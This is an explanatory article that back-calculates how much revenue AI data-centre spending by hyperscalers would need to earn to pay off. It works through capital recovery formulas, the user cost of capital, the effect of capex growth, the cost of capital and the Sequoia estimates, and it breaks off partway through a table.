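# What AI capital spending implies about future revenue, adoption and transformative AI

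## What is being calculated, and from what spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. In artificial intelligence (AI), these assets are chips, servers, the buildings that house them and the equipment that powers them. A company pays up front and earns the money back later if it gets enough customers. Since 2023 the sums have become so large that investors, banks and consultancies start from the spending and calculate how much revenue somebody would have to earn for it to pay off. The answers are usually hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars a year. People cite them in arguments over whether the spending is a bubble and whether the spenders are betting on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

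Suppose a company buys $100 of servers that work for five years and are then worthless. The company spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on electricity, staff and other running costs, which leaves a cash margin of 60%. To recover the $100, it needs $20 a year after running costs, or about $33 a year in revenue. But investors could have put their $100 elsewhere, so they also want a yearly return, called the required return. If that return is 10%, the company needs about $26 a year after running costs, or about $44 a year in revenue.

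That $44 is the required revenue. The $100 comes from the accounts, while the five years, the 60% and the 10% are assumptions. An analyst who instead assumes three years, 50% and 15% gets about $88 a year from the same $100.

The $44 is also an annual figure. Over five years the servers bring in about $220, their lifetime revenue, so confusing the two numbers produces an error of a factor of five. Other published figures cover different periods. *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, an article by 赵 in the Chinese financial press, reports a Goldman Sachs figure of $1.42 trillion, which is the total for 2028 to 2030, or a little over $470 billion a year. AI companies often report run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. In a growing business, run-rate revenue is higher than actual sales over the past year. A company whose monthly sales climb steadily from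 $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December has sold $18 billion over the year, but its run-rate in December is $24 billion.

Accountants spread the $100 over the servers' useful life and deduct $20 from profit each year, a charge called depreciation. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the biggest spenders, Google's parent company, Alphabet, put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. Alphabet generally writes off the servers and networking equipment over six years, while the data centres have lives of seven to 40 years. Because a company pays for these assets before it records most of the depreciation, it can report healthy profits during a building boom while its cash runs down. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash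 flow (cash from operations minus capex) of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, 70% less than a year before.

### From the customer back to the chip maker

An estimate of required revenue needs to state which companies must earn it, because several companies, each with its own revenue, stand between the person who uses an AI product and the factory that made the chip.

Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 for a tool that reviews contracts. The software company pays $40 of that to a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to use its model. The model developer pays $25 of the $40 to a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, for computing time. The cloud provider has already paid builders and equipment suppliers for the data centre, and server makers for the machines inside it. The server makers have in turn paid chip makers such as Nvidia. Real companies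 often occupy several of these positions. Google sells AI products, develops models, runs a cloud and designs its own chips, while Meta has no large cloud business to help pay for its data centres.

Payments between the law firm and the cloud provider happen at roughly the time somebody uses the tool. But the chip maker books the full price of its chips on delivery, while the cloud provider recovers that cost over years, so chip sales can boom well before the law firms pay anything. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects the world's chip makers to take in $1.6 trillion in 2026, with 36.5% of it, or about $580 billion, coming from AI data centres. The chip makers keep that money even if the servers never earn back their cost.

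Adding up revenue along the chain counts the same money repeatedly. In the example, the three companies nearest the customer report $165 between them, though the law firm paid only $100. Gartner's broad totals for AI spending probably have this problem. Gartner (2026) forecast in May that worldwide AI spending would reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, including $1.43 trillion for infrastructure, which covers AI chips, AI servers and rented AI computing. The same chip may therefore be counted once as a chip, again as part of a server and a third time in the rent. Such totals are useful for sizing markets but are a poor starting point for a back-calculation.

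The best-known estimates measure revenue at different points in the chain. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, starts from chip sales and works up to the companies that sell AI products to end users. The consultancy Bain stops lower, and its 2025 figure of $2 trillion is for cloud revenue (Mitchell, 2025, *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*). Goldman Sachs also estimates what the cloud companies must earn, while JPMorgan's $650 billion is for the AI industry as a whole. In the law firm example, the same servers need $25 of revenue measured at the cloud provider or $100 measured at the customer, so two analysts who agree on every assumption could still publish figures that differ fourfold.

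### How much the companies are spending

Most of the spending comes from a few hyperscalers, the companies that build computing capacity at the largest scale. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $155 billion in 2023. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts it at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Their guidance to investors for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, more than four times the 2023 level. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

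| Company | Capex in 2025 ($bn) | Guidance for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416 | 720–740 |

Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027, and Alphabet has told them to expect a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars.

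TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks the same four companies plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

These forecasts have quickly become outdated. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast $520 billion for 2026 from eight of the nine companies (ByteDance was not yet included). By May, TrendForce (2026) had raised its forecast to $830 billion for all nine. A required-revenue estimate from late 2025 can be far too low today because it was based on too low a spending forecast.

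Part of the increase comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 while shipments grow by almost 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 40%. Some of that rise reflects a shift to larger systems, and some reflects shortages, especially of memory chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. The 68% is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts, in which all servers and networking equipment, including memory, made up only about 65% of infrastructure spending. Still, memory's share is clearly rising, and this matters for the back-calculation because more expensive memory raises the revenue a data centre has to earn without adding to the computing it can sell. Unless cloud providers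 can pass the cost on to customers, each dollar of capex becomes harder to recover.

### Why the totals differ

Published forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and much of the gap comes from what the forecasters chose to count. The most obvious difference is which companies they include, and even people reporting the numbers get this wrong. The headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) attributes the bank's forecast for eight companies to just four. The highest forecast is Gartner's for worldwide AI infrastructure spending, which rose from $1.89 trillion in May to $2.4 trillion by November, according to *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026). *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports JPMorgan's forecast, from its midyear outlook.

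| Forecaster | What the figure covers | 2026 ($bn) | 2027 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | All capex of four US companies | 720–740 (company guidance) | about 1,000 |
| JPMorgan, in Estrada | Capex of the hyperscalers | 650 | over 1,100 |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | All capex of nine US and Chinese companies | 957 | over 1,500 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Insider Monkey | AI infrastructure spending of eight companies | – | about 1,600 |
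| Gartner, in Gartner (2026) and Shepherd (2027) | AI infrastructure worldwide, including chips and rented computing | 1,432 | 2,400 |

JPMorgan's $650 billion for 2026 is spending. It is separate from the bank's better-known figure of $650 billion a year, which is the revenue that would be needed. The bank also estimates that AI capex worldwide will total $5.5 trillion through 2030. Because that sum covers several years, it isn't comparable to a single year's sales.

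Companies also define capex differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Alphabet and Oracle report only the cash they pay for property and equipment, while Microsoft also includes finance leases, which are contracts that amount to buying equipment in instalments. In 2025 these leases came to $29 billion, about a quarter of Microsoft's total, which a cash-only count would miss. Epoch AI applied one definition to five companies' regulatory filings and found capex growth of 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

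Some investment never appears as capex. Meta placed a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana in a separate entity, of which it owns 20%. Meta will pay to use the buildings and book the payments as running costs. Capex also excludes promises of future spending. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its capex for the year, though these include inventory and energy as well as computing equipment.

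The companies do not disclose how much of their capex is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, delivery trucks and a satellite network, and in the third quarter of 2026 about 35% of its capex went to something other than its cloud division, AWS. AWS itself also serves many customers who do not use it for AI. Goldman Sachs, according to 赵, puts the capex of six companies at $633 billion for 2023 to 2025, while Fitzgerald's annual totals for just four companies add up to $822 billion over the same years. Presumably Goldman left out spending that it did not regard as AI. Starting from total capex overstates the revenue AI needs to earn, because the total includes items such as Amazon's trucks. Leaving out leases and off-balance-sheet projects understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

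### Three ways from spending to revenue

The crudest method, used in Sequoia's estimates, multiplies chip sales by one constant to cover the rest of the data centre and by another to leave a margin for the company that uses it. The method needs almost no data and anybody can check it, but it leaves out asset life and required return.

Bain's figures rest on a capex-to-revenue ratio, which is a year's capex divided by the same year's revenue. The analyst picks a ratio that a healthy business could sustain, then calculates the revenue needed for forecast spending to match it. Bain's 2025 numbers, $500 billion of yearly investment and $2 trillion of revenue, imply a ratio of 25%. Its 2026 numbers, reported in The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), imply the same ratio, with up to $1.5 trillion of yearly investment and $6 trillion of revenue by 2031. Actual ratios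 are far higher. Platformonomics puts 2025 capex at 39% of revenue for Microsoft, 44% for Meta and over 75% for AWS. Either revenue will catch up or spending will slow, and the method does not predict which.

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs instead choose a target yearly return for investors, make assumptions about asset lives and costs, and solve for the revenue needed, much as in the example of the $100 of servers. This method is the most complete, but it also requires the analyst to choose the most numbers.

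All of them resemble an older technique for valuing shares. The textbook method is to forecast the cash a company will generate and discount it at the required return. Because the forecast is the weak part, some analysts start from the share price and work out what growth would justify it, which is called expectations investing or reverse discounted-cash-flow analysis. If that growth looks absurd, the share is probably too expensive.

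The AI version uses capex as an imperfect substitute for the share price. A share price comes from many buyers and sellers and already averages over good and bad outcomes, whereas capex is decided by the managers of a few companies. Managers should invest whenever they expect at least the required return, so the required revenue is the minimum that would make the spending worthwhile, and they may hope for much more. They may also be spending to protect an existing business. Google's search engine, for instance, could lose users to AI chatbots. If data centres keep those users at Google, part of the payoff is advertising revenue that Google would otherwise have lost, which won't appear as new AI sales.

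## The general formula: return, asset life, margin and growth

The $44 of required revenue on $100 of servers follows from a formula that works for any amount of spending. Let K be the capex, T the useful life in years, r the required return and m the cash margin. Suppose the assets bring in the same revenue, R, at the end of each year for T years and are then worthless. After running costs, the owner keeps m × R each year.

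A dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1 / (1 + r) today, because that smaller sum, invested at r, would grow to a dollar. A dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1 / (1 + r)^2, and so on. The purchase just pays back when the discounted cash adds up to the price:

K = m × R × [1 / (1 + r) + 1 / (1 + r)^2 + … + 1 / (1 + r)^T]

The terms in the bracket add up to (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r. Turned upside down, that sum is the capital recovery factor, the yearly payment per dollar invested that returns the dollar plus the required return over the asset's life:

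a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

Banks use the same factor to set the payments on a fixed-rate loan. Required revenue is then:

R = K × a / m

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend slightly less than $750 billion in 2026. If K is $750 billion, the return is 10% and the assets last five years, then a is 0.264 and the owners need $198 billion a year after running costs. Of this, $150 billion replaces the capital and $48 billion is the return on it. With a 50% margin, they need revenue of about $396 billion a year, or $1.98 trillion over the five years.

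Since R is proportional to K, any percentage error in the capex figure produces the same percentage error in R. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts the AI share of the biggest spenders' capex at about 75%. Counting only that share lowers the $396 billion to $297 billion.

### The same sum as a rent

Economists call the K × a part of the formula the user cost of capital, a concept that a 1963 paper by Dale Jorgenson made central to the study of investment. *Dale W. Jorgenson* (Fernald, 2022) describes it as an implicit rent, the amount a company should charge itself each year for using a machine it owns.

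Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, derived the rent much as above, by setting the price of a machine equal to the discounted value of all its future rents. The difference is in how the machine ages. The capital recovery factor assumes full output for T years and then nothing, while Jorgenson assumed that a machine loses a constant fraction of its capacity each year. If q is the price of a new machine and δ is that fraction, the rent c is:

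c = q × (r + δ) − (the year's change in q)

For a $100 server with r at 10% and δ at 20%, the rent is about $30 in the first year. If the price of an equivalent new server also falls by $15 that year, the rent rises to about $45, because the owner has to recover the loss in value. This matters for AI chips because their owners compete with buyers of the next, cheaper generation. The capital recovery factor has no term for falling prices, so an analyst using it can account for them only by shortening T.

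Using one asset life, T, for everything is crude. As Fernald points out, a dollar of equipment has to rent for more than a dollar of office building because the equipment wears out sooner. Suppose 35% of the $750 billion, which is Alphabet's share for data centres, buys buildings that last 20 years, and the rest buys assets that last five. Required revenue then falls from $396 billion to about $319 billion a year, though the owners would have to replace the servers after five years to keep the buildings useful.

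In Jorgenson's theory, the firm takes current and future prices and interest rates as given and works out how much capital to hold. The AI calculation instead starts from the capital and solves for the rent.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, uses a condition close to R = K × a / m. Each year's AI revenue must cover depreciation, running costs and a charge of r on the invested capital. If invested capital means what remains after depreciation, the charge shrinks as the servers age. For the $750 billion, required revenue then falls from $450 billion in the first year to $330 billion in the fifth. Discounted at 10%, that stream has the same present value as five annual payments of $396 billion, so the two methods differ only in when the revenue must arrive.

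Companies rent out AI servers, so we can compare the implicit rent with a real one. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) examines Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips. At on-demand prices, a year's rent for one rack is well above its entire capital cost plus a year's running costs. At a 10% return, the formula gives a yearly rent equal to the running costs plus only about 26% of the capital cost. On these figures, the owner would get all its money back within a year and make a profit for the other four.

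That is probably too optimistic for most of the capacity. On-demand prices apply to short bookings, racks can sit idle between customers, and large customers on multi-year contracts presumably pay much less. But it shows that the required rents are not absurd by the market standards of early 2026.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table keeps K at $750 billion and T at five years.

| Required return | Cash margin | Required revenue per year ($bn) | Lifetime revenue ($bn) |
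|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 6% | 50% | 356 | 1,780 |
| 10% | 50% | 396 | 1,980 |
| 20% | 50% | 502 | 2,510 |
| 10% | 60% | 330 | 1,650 |
| 10% | 40% | 495 | 2,470 |
| 10% | 30% | 660 | 3,300 |

At a 0% return, the owners only get their money back, and they still need $300 billion a year in revenue. Doubling the return from 10% to 20% raises required revenue by only 27%, whereas cutting the margin from 50% to 30% raises it by 67%. The return has a smaller effect because the servers wear out so fast that most of each payment goes to replacing the capital. For a building that lasts 20 years, the same doubling would raise the yearly payment by 75%.

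Because a large change in the return barely changes the revenue required, a small shortfall in revenue changes the return a lot. Suppose the owners planned on $396 billion a year and got 20% less. If running costs fell in proportion, their return would drop from 10% to about 2%. If running costs stayed at the planned $198 billion, they would keep about $119 billion a year, or $594 billion over five years, and would never recover the $750 billion they invested. The second case is probably closer to what would happen with a half-empty data centre, because idle chips use less electricity but the staff, maintenance and any rent on the building cost much the same.

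The formula also leaves out tax and delay. Jorgenson's 1963 version included tax, and Fernald describes later work that added quite detailed tax rules. With a 21% tax on profits, and the cost of the servers deducted evenly over five years, the $396 billion becomes about $421 billion. If the company can deduct the whole cost immediately, the figure returns to $396 billion, because the government in effect pays 21% of the purchase and takes 21% of the proceeds. If the servers sit for a year waiting for a building or a power connection, every payment arrives a year later and required revenue rises by 10%, from $396 billion to $435 billion.

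### Adding growth

The calculation so far assumes a single purchase. In practice the companies buy more every year, so each year's revenue comes from several vintages, where a vintage is all the assets bought in one year. If assets last five years and start earning the year after purchase, five vintages are generating revenue at any time.

If capex grows at a rate g, last year's was this year's divided by 1 + g, the year before's was this year's divided by (1 + g)^2, and so on. The stock of assets in use is then this year's capex multiplied by:

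N = (1 − (1 + g)^−T) / g

With no growth, N is simply T. Every dollar in the stock needs a / m of revenue a year, so required revenue for the whole stock is this year's capex × N × a / m. Dividing capex by that revenue gives the capex-to-revenue ratio at which every vintage exactly pays back:

capex / revenue = m / (a × N)

The table uses the same 10% return, five-year life and 50% margin as before. Its last row uses the growth rate that Epoch AI measured for five large spenders between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

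| Capex growth per year | N | Capex-to-revenue ratio consistent with payback | Capex as a multiple of cash left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 3.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.04 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 72% | 1.30 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

So a company whose capex is 93% of its revenue could be healthy if capex is growing at 40% a year and the revenue keeps coming. The ratio is high because this year's revenue comes from the smaller purchases of earlier years. The last column shows why companies borrow. When capex grows at exactly the required return, the cash from the old servers just pays for the new ones. When it grows faster, even a healthy company has to get some of the money elsewhere.

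*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon generated $42.4 billion of cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, or 1.8 times as much. Oracle generated $23.1 billion and spent $28.5 billion. Amazon's ratio is close to the 1.86 in the table, but this is mostly coincidence, because its cash flow includes its retail business and its capex includes warehouses.

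Published capex-to-revenue ratios have the same problem. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds substantially higher ratios at the seven largest US technology companies than at other firms in the index. These ratios divide all capex by all revenue, including revenue from advertising and office software businesses that long predate the AI build-out. To test whether AI pays back, an analyst would need the ratio of AI capex to AI revenue, and the companies publish neither figure in full.

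We can still use the formula to estimate how required revenue should have climbed. If we treat all capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta since 2023 as spending on AI servers with a five-year life, and use $730 billion for 2026, required revenue is $214 billion in 2025, $434 billion in 2026 and $819 billion in 2027. These figures are too high for the four companies, because their capex also includes warehouses and long-lived buildings. The pattern is more informative than the levels. Capex in 2025 was nearly twice the revenue needed that year, and required revenue roughly doubles in each of the next two years.

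It also keeps rising after the boom ends. Suppose capex grows at 40% a year until it reaches $750 billion and then stays there. In the year it reaches $750 billion, required revenue is about $805 billion. Five years later all five vintages at work cost $750 billion each, and required revenue is $1.98 trillion a year. Sales have to grow by about 20% a year for five years after the spending has stopped growing. (The $1.98 trillion equals the lifetime revenue of one vintage because five vintages each earning for one year bring in as much as one vintage earning for five.)

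The growth adjustment shows that a high ratio is compatible with payback, but a build-out that was going to fail would have the same ratio. At 40% growth, about 60% of the capital in use dates from the previous two years, so most of the revenue that would justify it is still to come. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* compares the risk to that of the fibre-optic networks that telecoms companies overbuilt around 2000. The fibre eventually proved useful, but often too late to benefit the people who had financed it.

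Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies will invest almost $4.5 trillion over three years, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). On the assumptions above, the assets bought in those years would have to generate nearly $12 trillion of revenue over their lives.

Some of the later revenue is already under contract, but circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another, can make those contracts less secure. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund review of 14 such deals, which exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If a company that made these commitments gets into trouble, its suppliers lose the expected revenue and the value of their investment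 in it at the same time.

### What return to require

Analysts usually set r to the cost of capital, which is the average return that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much money each group supplies. They can look up what lenders charge, but they have to estimate the return shareholders require, which should be higher because shareholders get paid last.

In November 2026, Meta offered 5.85% on dollar notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on notes due in 2033, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Moody's rates the debt Aa3, its fourth-highest grade. 金融界 reports that the longest dollar notes, due in 2056, yielded 2.2 percentage points more than US government bonds, a premium almost 0.9 points higher than Meta had paid in April. Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026) gives euro rates ranging from 4.3% on notes due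 in 2031 to 6.4% on notes due in 2065.

Other borrowers pay different rates, which a single r for the whole industry hides. Meta's euro borrowing cost 1.4 times what Alphabet's did, according to *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026). SpaceX and Oracle were at the expensive end, with long-dated yields of about 7.3% and 7.8% in the summer of 2026, according to a market blog post, *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026).

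Debt has also become a bigger part of the financing. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in 2025, then $40 billion in dollars and €9 billion in euros by mid-November 2026. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted this shift from operating cash flow to debt.

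Lenders charge less than shareholders want, but more debt makes both groups more nervous, so it may not lower the overall cost of capital. S&P has kept Meta's rating at AA- but cut the outlook to negative, as 정 (2026) reports in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. The borrowing may also push up interest rates more widely. A study by the Asian research body AMRO, summarised by Newsroom America, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements raised ten-year US government yields by nearly 0.04 percentage points. An increase that small barely changes required revenue, since even a full percentage point on r, from 10% to 11%, adds only about $10 billion a year to the $396 billion.

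A bond yield is still too low a value for r. Meta's lenders have a claim on the whole company, including an advertising business that could repay them if every AI server failed. A data centre without that backing would pay a higher interest rate. CleanSpark, which is building one for Meta, had to make big concessions to investors to get its financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

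Shareholders' required return is harder to estimate. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that share prices have risen far above what debt markets imply. This could mean that shareholders accept a low return or that they expect enormous profits, and we can't tell which from the price alone. For example, a company that raises three-quarters of its money from shareholders who require 11%, and the rest from lenders at 6%, has a cost of capital of 9.75%. So 10% seems a fair round number for a hyperscaler with ordinary risks.

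Demand for AI is unusually risky. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the $750 billion of assets earns nothing. To average a 10% return, the owners need $396 billion divided by 0.75, or $528 billion a year, if the assets succeed. The return in those successful cases is about 22%. An analyst can allow for failure by dividing by the probability of success or by using a higher r, but doing both counts the risk twice.

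Uncertainty can raise the required return even when the average outcome is acceptable, because the buyer could wait. Suppose a company can buy $100 of servers now or in a year. Demand is equally likely to be strong, which leaves $40 a year after running costs, or weak, which leaves $13. Buying now yields an average of $26.50 a year, just above the $26.38 needed for a 10% return, so the expected gain is about 50 cents in today's money. If the company waits and buys only if demand is strong, its expected gain is about $23.50. With the same $27 gap between strong and weak demand, the average would have to reach about $38 a year for buying now to be better. That is equivalent to a required return of about 26%, and on $750 billion it would mean revenue of about $565 billion a year.

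Waiting looks attractive in this example because it assumes that servers will cost the same next year, that a year is enough to learn what demand will be, and that no competitor will take the customers. The last assumption is doubtful for cloud companies. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that they could lose business customers and partnerships with model developers by holding back. If waiting means losing the market, the case for requiring a 26% return disappears, and about 10% is enough again. But defensive spending can still lose money, and the reason for spending doesn't change the formula's result.

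## Sequoia's fixed multipliers: from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, popularised the back-calculation. He takes Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, doubles them to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubles the result to leave a 50% margin for the companies that use the chips. Required revenue is therefore always four times those sales.

In *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), Cahn expected Nvidia's run-rate to reach $50 billion by the end of the year and multiplied that by four to get $200 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) lists the later results. Dividing each of them by four gives the Nvidia run-rate behind it. The last column of the table gives Platformonomics' count of capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the same year.

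| Date of estimate | Nvidia run-rate ($bn) | Doubled for the data centre ($bn) | Doubled for the margin ($bn) | Capex of four companies that year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 155 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 251 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 | 416 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 720–740 (guidance) |

Required revenue rose 7.5-fold in three years because Nvidia's run-rate rose by the same factor. The series doesn't show whether demand for AI kept up, because the calculation uses no data about customers.

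Cahn also reaches $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026. He describes the two methods as consistent over the three years. They match well for 2025 and 2026, but twice Nvidia's run-rate was about 35% below the four companies' capex in 2023 and 20% above it in 2024.

Even the recent match is partly luck. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in roughly the same quarter, so at most 29 cents of each dollar went to Nvidia, compared with the 50 cents that Cahn's rule assumes. The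 rule's estimate still comes close to the four companies' spending because it also includes Nvidia's sales to other customers.

### Rerunning the formula

The July figure assumed that Nvidia's data-centre sales would reach about $94 billion a quarter by the end of the year. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, or $430 billion a year at that pace. Applying the same multiple of four gives $1.7 trillion.

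Cahn normally uses a forecast for the coming months, which gives a higher number. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter at about $130 billion, and data centres brought in 93% of last quarter's revenue. If that share holds, the formula gives required revenue of $1.9 trillion. But the coming quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer, and correcting for it lowers the figure to about $1.8 trillion. The formula is sensitive to such details because it multiplies a quarter's sales by 16.

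Relying on forecasts mattered most in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* reported that Nvidia had sold about $19 billion of data-centre chips in its latest quarter. Sixteen times that is only about $300 billion, so half of the $600 billion depended on sales that Nvidia had not yet made. The 2025 forecast was close. Nvidia's latest growth rate implies data-centre revenue of about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, and 16 times that is about $820 billion, compared with Cahn's $840 billion.

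### What the doublings stand for

The multiplier has stayed at four, but Cahn has changed what it covers.

In 2023, Cahn doubled spending on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, to account for the data centre, because he assumed that every dollar spent on a GPU would require another dollar of energy to run it. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival venture capital firm a16z, replied that electricity costs only about 15 cents over five years for each dollar of hardware, according to *a16z investor* in the newsletter Ben's Bites. If only that figure is changed, the $200 billion falls to $115 billion.

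Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn's 2024 update, kept the doubling but used it to estimate the total cost of ownership, including buildings and backup generators as well as energy. In a footnote, Cahn supported the 50% share for chips with a slide from Nvidia's *Investor Presentation* (2023). On that slide, a data centre with 16,000 GPUs costs about $1 billion over four years, split between the chips, the networking, and building and operating the facility. Nvidia's data-centre revenue already includes networking equipment, so doubling all of it probably overstates the total slightly.

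By 2026 the same doubling covered only capital spending, meaning the chips and everything else a company has to buy to build the data centre. It no longer included electricity, which now has to be paid for out of the margin.

The 50% margin also covers more companies in 2026 than it did in 2023. In 2023 Cahn assigned it to the end user of the chips, such as Tesla or a start-up, and assigned no margin to the cloud provider in between. He acknowledged that a profit for the cloud provider would raise the total. If the provider had kept 30% of its revenue, for example, the $200 billion would have become $286 billion. In 2026 Cahn spreads a single 50% margin across the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product. Under the 2023 definitions, the cloud provider's profit would be added to the $1.5 trillion, so the 2023 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable.

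Judging by the slide that Cahn cites, a single 50% margin seems low if both companies have to share it. Nvidia estimated that renting out the 16,000 GPUs at $4 an hour for four years would bring in about $2.5 billion, though the total would be closer to $2.2 billion even if customers rented every chip for every hour. If chips are half of the $1 billion cost, the cloud provider's revenue is more than four times the price of the chips. A product company that wants a 50% margin after paying that rent would have to charge its customers around nine times the price of the chips. Nine is probably too high, because Nvidia had an interest in making its chips look profitable and few data centres are full all the time. But four is low if both companies are to earn the margins they would like.

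### The missing return, life and date

Cahn's formula is the general one with a required return of zero. The owner then needs to recover K / T each year. With a cash margin of m, the required revenue is K / (T × m) per year and K / m over the asset's life. The asset life cancels out, so Cahn doesn't have to choose one. With $750 billion of capex and a 50% margin, the required lifetime revenue is $1.5 trillion whether the servers last three years or ten.

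If running costs take the other half of revenue, $1.5 trillion only returns the investors' money. A return of 10% a year over five years would require $1.98 trillion. But running costs may well take less than half, in which case Cahn's figure does include a return. Over five years, $1.5 trillion is $300 billion a year. If all the running costs between the data centre and the customer, including electricity and staff, take 40% of that, the investors earn about 6% a year. If those costs take 30%, the investors earn about 12%. Cahn doesn't give the share that running costs take, so his $1.5 trillion is consistent with either a decent investment or a poor one.

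He doesn't say when the revenue has to arrive either. The $1.5 trillion comes to $500 billion a year if the assets last three years and $250 billion if they last six.

### Lifetime revenue and the "hole"

Cahn's 2023 post describes the $200 billion as lifetime revenue for one year's purchases, and his 2026 post describes the $1.5 trillion the same way. His 2024 post doesn't use the word "lifetime", and many readers have taken its $600 billion for an annual requirement. Tom's Hardware put "per year" in its headline, and Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* still called the figure annual revenue in 2026, alongside an estimate that the whole AI industry's direct revenue was $40–60 billion in 2025. If servers last five years, reading the $600 billion as annual overstates Cahn's requirement fivefold.

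Summaries of TechCrunch's July 2026 article on AI's "$3 trillion question" contain a different error. They give $1.5 trillion as the amount companies are spending in 2026, but in Cahn's post that figure is revenue, and spending is about $750 billion.

Cahn's own comparisons suggest that the $200 billion is an annual figure. In 2023 he compared it with generous guesses at yearly AI revenue: $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and a reported $1 billion for OpenAI. These total $71 billion, and he called the shortfall a "$125B+ hole". In 2024 he added a few more companies, which brought the total to about $100 billion, and put the hole at $500 billion.

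Subtracting a year's revenue from a lifetime requirement is valid if capex is constant, because the industry then needs one full lifetime amount every year. But capex was growing quickly, so the next table applies the growth adjustment from the general formula, with a five-year life and Cahn's implicit return of zero.

| Capex growth per year | Share of the lifetime figure needed this year | Of $600bn (2024) | Of $1,500bn (2026) |
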